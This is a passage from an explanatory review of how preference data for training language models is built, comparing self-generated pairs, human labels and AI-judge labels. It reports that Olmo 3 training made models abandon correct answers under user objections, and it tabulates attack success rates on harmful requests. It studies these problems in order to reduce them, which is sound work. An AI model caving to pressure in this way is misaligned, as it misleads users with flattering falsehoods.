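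Adding more judges helps only if their mistakes differ, and reversing the order of answers does not remove a bias they all share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with ratings by model judges and humans. The model judges' ratings tended to match the self-descriptions, whereas human ratings of the same texts did not. The model judges' ratings of wordiness also correlated more strongly with text length than the human ratings did (0.87 against 0.44).

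### Outside checks and their price

A check can expose a blind spot only if its result can contradict the model. The checks below do this in different ways.

| Check | What it can expose | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with known answers | False beliefs about anything on the list | Someone has to write the answers and keep them current |
| Proof checker, or running the code | Faulty reasoning or code, however convincing | Works only for tasks with a formal statement, which may itself be wrong |
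| Specialist reading random answers | Errors that nobody thought to list | Many hours of expensive work if the errors are rare |
| Judge from another model family | Habits peculiar to the first family | Cheap, but both may have learned the same misconception |
| Second training run with labels reversed | Hidden traits that the pairs carry | Another training run, and no help with errors common to both prompts |

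*Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that judge models can favour models from their own family and models that behave like them. A different brand name is therefore weak evidence that a judge is independent of the model it judges. For the belief about antibiotics, it may be no evidence at all, because the misconception is widespread on the web and any model might have absorbed it.

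Review by a specialist is the most general check, and the time it takes depends on how rare the error is. If 2% of answers contain the error, a random sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% do, the specialist has to read about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one, which takes 250 hours at five minutes each. Sampling only questions about medicines would greatly reduce that time, but the designer would first have to suspect that medicines are the problem.

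The specialist's verdicts can also be used to test whether the model exceeds the designer's judgement. The designer sees the same questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and picks one without seeing the verdicts. On 100 questions, guessing gives between 40 and 60 correct choices about 95% of the time. If the designer scores in that range and the trained model answers 80 of the questions correctly, the model is correctly answering questions that its designer could not have judged. Running the starting model and the prompted model on the same questions takes little extra work and shows whether they could already do this before preference training.

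## Comparison with human-labelled and AI-feedback datasets

Most preference datasets contain judgements from outside the model being trained. Other models usually write the answers, and people or other models choose between them. Comparing these datasets with a model's own prompted answers gives some idea of how useful the outside judgement is.

### How the main datasets came about

HH-RLHF, which Anthropic published in 2022, has about 170,000 comparisons from crowdworkers who talked to a language model and chose between two answers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *More is Less* that a single model with 52 billion parameters wrote most of the answers in HH-RLHF's main harmlessness set. PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, also has human labels, but its answers come from several versions of the open model Alpaca. Liu and colleagues used a training set of 297,000 examples.

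Human labels can convey aims that nobody wrote down. In the earlier example of a clinic's assistant, raters who compare short and detailed answers show which length they prefer, even if no prompt mentions length. But a crowdworker's preferences may differ from the designer's.

The labels are also noisy. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022), which describes HH-RLHF, reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. A yes-or-no label that is right 63% of the time carries about 0.05 bits of information. If no two comparisons repeated each other, 170,000 such labels could still convey about 8,000 bits about what people want, compared with one bit from the clinic designer's prompt.

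In AI-feedback datasets, the other common kind, stronger models write and judge the answers. For UltraFeedback, four models from a pool of 17 answered each of about 64,000 queries, and GPT-4 rated the answers. The Tülu 3 preference data start from 271,000 queries. According to Geng and colleagues, strong models such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct answered them, and GPT-4o scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response, and a lower-scoring answer became the rejected one. The scoring alone cost about $10,000.

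These datasets can supply another model's knowledge. If one of the larger models knows the new maximum dose of a medicine, its answers can teach that dose to a model that has never seen it. The datasets reflect human preferences only through the judge, and how well a judge matches people depends on the answers it compares. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with people around 65% of the time, while Liu and colleagues found that it matched 85.2% of the human labels in PKU-SafeRLHF.

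### Prompted pairs against human labels

Liu and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on PKU-SafeRLHF's human labels, once with reinforcement learning and once with DPO. GPT-4 then compared each model with the one they had trained with DLMA. The DLMA model won 40% and lost 38% of comparisons with the reinforcement learning model, and won 45% and lost 34% of those with the DPO model. With 2,000 test queries, chance alone can shift such a margin by about four points either way, so the DLMA model tied with the reinforcement learning model and beat the DPO model.

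Another result from Liu and colleagues suggests that human labels produced a better model than self-generated pairs when both were used with reinforcement learning. The model trained on self-generated pairs with reinforcement learning instead of DPO lost to DLMA by 42% to 15%, while the one trained on human labels lost by only two points. However, GPT-4 never compared the two reinforcement learning models directly.

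The origin of the answers may explain the reversal. DPO trains only on the answers in the dataset, and other models wrote those in PKU-SafeRLHF. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, whoever wrote the original pairs. DLMA's lead over DPO with human labels may therefore come from training on the model's own text and have little to do with label quality. A cleaner test would be to train on human labels of DLMA's own pairs. Liu and colleagues collected such labels for 1,000 pairs but did not train on them.

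Yang and colleagues measured how often the reward models behind RLCD and AI feedback agreed with human choices in HH-RLHF, but they did not train a model on human labels alone to compare with RLCD. A separate experiment provides a useful comparison. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained OPT-125M, a model with only 125 million parameters, on 30% of the human labels and tested it on the rest. The table gives the percentage of human choices that each reward model predicted correctly.

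| Source of the training labels | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback from LLaMA-7B | 35.6 | 60.6 |
| RLCD with LLaMA-7B | 52.4 | 64.4 |
| AI feedback from LLaMA-30B | 45.7 | 66.2 |
| RLCD with LLaMA-30B | 55.9 | 66.7 |
| 30% of the human labels, OPT-125M | 69.1 | 64.2 |

The last row comes from different test pairs, so small differences between it and the other rows are not meaningful. On helpfulness, a predictor built from two four-word phrases predicted human choices about as well as one built from thousands of human labels, but it used a model more than fifty times as large. On harmlessness, the predictor built from the sixteen pairs of phrases did much worse than the one built from human labels.

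Random errors in the human labels can't explain that second gap, because they limit every predictor and the tiny model still reached 69%. The raters must have followed a regular pattern that RLCD's phrases didn't capture. Yang and colleagues point out that the raters' instructions may not have matched the RLCD prompts. People's actual aims may have differed from what the model associated with the designer's words, although regular biases among the raters would produce the same gap.

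Yang and colleagues also compared RLCD with AI feedback when human-labelled pairs made up 20% of the data for each. GPT-4 preferred RLCD in 68.9% of comparisons on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, down from 84.8% and 85.4% without human data. Adding human labels thus removed most of RLCD's advantage on helpfulness. The test compared the two mixtures only with each other, so it does not show whether either beats training on the human pairs alone.

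### Two small models against a strong judge

The Tülu 3 data can be used to test how much an expensive judge adds. In the experiment described earlier, Geng and colleagues kept the Tülu 3 queries but replaced the answers and labels. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's answers to those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without anyone checking which answer in a pair was better. Generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation.

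Those cheap pairs raised the model's average score from 57.2 to 63.4. The original data raised it to 63.0, even though GPT-4o had rated the original chosen answers higher, at 4.44 out of 5 against 3.98. The 0.4-point lead comes almost entirely from the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2. Without it, both averages are 66.1, so the cheap pairs matched the original data without clearly beating them. The same held for another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the cheap pairs and to 54.8 with its own developers' data.

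Replacing the rule that the larger model's answer is always better with more careful labels from GPT-4o did not help either. GPT-4o agreed with the rule on 80.5% of the pairs of larger-model and smaller-model answers, and training on its labels gave an average score of 62.9.

These results are consistent with the experiments in which preference training made a model better than both of its teachers, but they are weaker evidence for opposed prompts. Qwen 2.5 3B was about level with the student on average but scored 63.1 on competition mathematics, about twice the student's 31.2. Training raised the student's score to 42.6. Some of that gain may have come from another model's knowledge, which two prompts to the student could not have supplied.

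The Allen Institute for AI has since used the recipe for its Olmo 3 models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) describes the data for the 7-billion-parameter version. In 125,000 pairs, the chosen answer comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from a pool generated by 23 open models. A further 10,000 pairs cover longer conversations.

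*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the two main kinds of pairs improved different skills, and that combining them worked better than using either alone. Its results also suggest that the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers matters. Using better models to write the answers did not at first improve on the previous dataset, but the judged pairs clearly beat it once the developers widened this gap.

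Not everyone has reproduced this success. Curci and colleagues found that pairs from two fixed models made OLMo2-1B-SFT slightly worse, while judged answers from many models improved it. The gap was largest on instruction following, where the judged data raised the score by 7.8 points and the two-model pairs lowered it by 0.3. The student's small size can't fully explain this, because models of up to 8 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. Training settings and the choice of queries also differed, and no experiment has yet separated these causes.

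### An unwanted trait in the Olmo 3 pairs

The recipe also made Olmo 3 7B more likely to abandon correct answers when challenged. Blank and colleagues asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly, then objected in one of eleven ways, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". They call switching to a wrong answer sycophantic agreement. For Olmo 3 7B, its rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after it, and later reinforcement learning did not bring it back down.

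Most of the increase came from the pairs written by two models. Training on those alone gave 35%, while the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 produced less than half of the full increase. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels on the two-model pairs, the rate fell to 0.6%.

The two models' own rates of giving in to objections explain this. Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 further training runs with different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The ideal formula for opposed prompts contains the same kind of ratio, $P_+/P_-$.

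Training on the official Tülu 3 data, which contains judged responses from a varied pool of models, slightly lowered the rate of sycophantic agreement. When Blank and colleagues had the two Qwen3 models answer the same queries instead, training on the new pairs more than doubled the rate.

Reading the data would not have exposed the problem. A search of the whole Olmo 3 dataset found only 11 conversations in which the user corrects a fact, and none in which a model then abandons a right answer. Removing up to 60,000 pairs flagged by a detection method made little difference.

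Two prompts to one model avoid the difference between a large model and a small one. But a model told to be helpful may also be more willing to give in than one told to be unhelpful, and training would then amplify that difference too. (Blank and colleagues did not test prompts, so this is an inference.)

### A stronger model's answers and safety

Wang and colleagues varied the source of the answers for safety training. They gave the same instruction training to six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then built preference data from 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF queries in several ways. For the self-generated version, each model wrote several answers to a query, and a separate reward model picked the best and worst. In other versions, the chosen answer came from GPT-4o, a larger open model or the human-labelled dataset, and the rejected answer came from the model being trained.

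After DPO, each model received 100 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o gave the reply the worst score on a five-point harm scale. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks for five of the versions.

| Model | Own answers, ranked | Original human-labelled pairs | Answers from 11 models, ranked | GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | Human-chosen answer over the model's own |
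|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10 | 22 | 25 | 53 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 27 | 30 | 56 | 64 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 30 | 31 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 3 | 25 | 5 | 52 | 56 |
| Qwen2 7B | 27 | 35 | 30 | 66 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29 | 41 | 39 | 66 | 68 |

Self-generated answers produced the safest model every time. Having people choose the better answer did not by itself make the model safe. The original human-labelled pairs did fairly well, but attack success rates roughly doubled or more when Wang and colleagues kept the human-chosen answers and replaced the rejected ones with the model's own. The methods scored within about two points of each other on general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

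The proposed explanation is that a model can distinguish GPT-4o's answers from its own by style. When pairs combined the two, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier separated chosen from rejected answers nearly perfectly. The model could reduce the loss without learning anything about safety. The best results came from pairs that the classifier could separate moderately well. Pairs that it separated very poorly probably contained too little information about safety.

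Wang and colleagues could not identify which feature was responsible. In the version with human-chosen answers, matching the lengths of the two answers changed the success rate only from 51% to 49%. Removing formatting marks raised it to 60%, and matching the answers' relevance gave 53%.

The size of the advantage also depends on how one measures safety. By a cruder test, which looks for stock refusal phrases, the ranked answers from eleven models gave the best or joint-best result for all six models trained. For Mistral 7B v0.3, the attack success rate by that test was 12% with those answers and 68% with the model's own. GPT-4o's judgements are more believable, because a reply can be harmless without a stock refusal. Still, the case against using answers from many models is weaker than the case against pairing GPT-4o's answers with the model's own, because self-generated pairs did better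 than those mixed pairs on five of six models even by the cruder test.

The experiment supports letting one model write both answers from opposed prompts, but not leaving out the outside judge, because the separate reward model decided which answers were safer. Opposed prompts might make the two answers easier to tell apart by style than two samples from a single prompt. A designer can check this by training a simple classifier on the pairs before training the model. If the classifier is almost always right, the next step is to find out what it relies on.

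### Spreading a few human labels further

Human labels and model labels can also work together. Afzali and colleagues trained a small model on some of the human labels, as in the earlier comparison, and let it label the remaining pairs. A larger model then learned from these new labels through DPO, with a weight on each pair:

$$C = 2\,\sigma(s_c-s_r)-1$$

Here $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the small model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers. A pair with equal scores has a weight of 0, a difference of 1 gives 0.46, and a difference of 3 gives 0.91. DLMA also gives doubtful pairs less weight, but it estimates confidence from the two prompts rather than learning it from people, as this method does.

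The table compares the method using 30% of the human labels with ordinary DPO using all of them. Each figure is the percentage of queries on which a reward model rated the final model's answer above the answer from a version without preference training.

| Dataset | OPT-1.3B, all human labels | OPT-1.3B, weighted labels | Qwen2.5-7B, all human labels | Qwen2.5-7B, weighted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
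| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 69.2 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 70.2 | 72.7 | 58.5 | 70.8 |
| HH-RLHF, both | 71.9 | 69.9 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| TL;DR, summaries | 54.2 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 64.4 |

The weighted labels did better in seven of eight comparisons. In another test, they scored slightly higher with only 20% of the human labels, at 70.3% against 69.7%. The small models disagreed with people on about a third of pairs, but their labels still worked well because the models learned the pattern common to many labels, which leaves out much of the random error in individual labels, and because the weights reduced the influence of the closest calls.

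The evidence has weaknesses. Each figure comes from a single training run, and all the judgments came from a reward model. The two methods also began with different instruction training, one on answers people chose and the other on answers the small model chose. If each model was scored against its own version from that stage, as it seems to have been, a weaker starting point would make a method look better.

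It is also easier to outperform a noisy human dataset than careful human judgement. Crowdworkers who choose quickly make many random errors, which a model can average out. Specialists with enough time, or the designer working through a few hundred difficult cases, would make far fewer. None of the comparisons here includes such labels.

Afzali and colleagues' confidence score could help allocate a limited budget for human labels. The model would label the pairs it is confident about, and people would label the rest. This would miss confident mistakes, such as a strong preference for answers claiming that antibiotics cure colds, so people would also need to check a random sample of the confident pairs.

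### Where developers still rely on people

Most of these experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, released between 2022 and 2025. Liu and colleagues say that DLMA's advantage has yet to be verified on larger models, especially against AI feedback. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the advantage may shrink, since the 30-billion-parameter model's own judgments matched or improved on labels from the prompts. Developers' descriptions of their own practice therefore usefully supplement the experiments.

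*Claude's Character* (Anthropic, 2024) describes character training, which uses no human-labelled answers. Claude writes messages relevant to a character trait, writes several answers to each that are meant to show the desired traits, and ranks the answers by how well they fit those traits. A preference model then learns from the rankings. People still construct and adjust the traits, and researchers closely check how each one changes the model's behaviour.

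The teams behind RLCD and *Open Character Training* likewise revised their wording after seeing early results, and Constitutional AI kept human comparisons for helpfulness.

In these cases, people mostly check the specification and the trained model's behaviour, and seldom the individual pairs. The Olmo 3 results suggest this is sensible, because the tendency to give in to users showed up in the model's behaviour but not in any single pair. Checking behaviour does, however, require someone to think of the right test. Blank and colleagues needed only questions with known answers and a list of objections, and a designer could run the same test under the positive and negative prompts before generating any training data.
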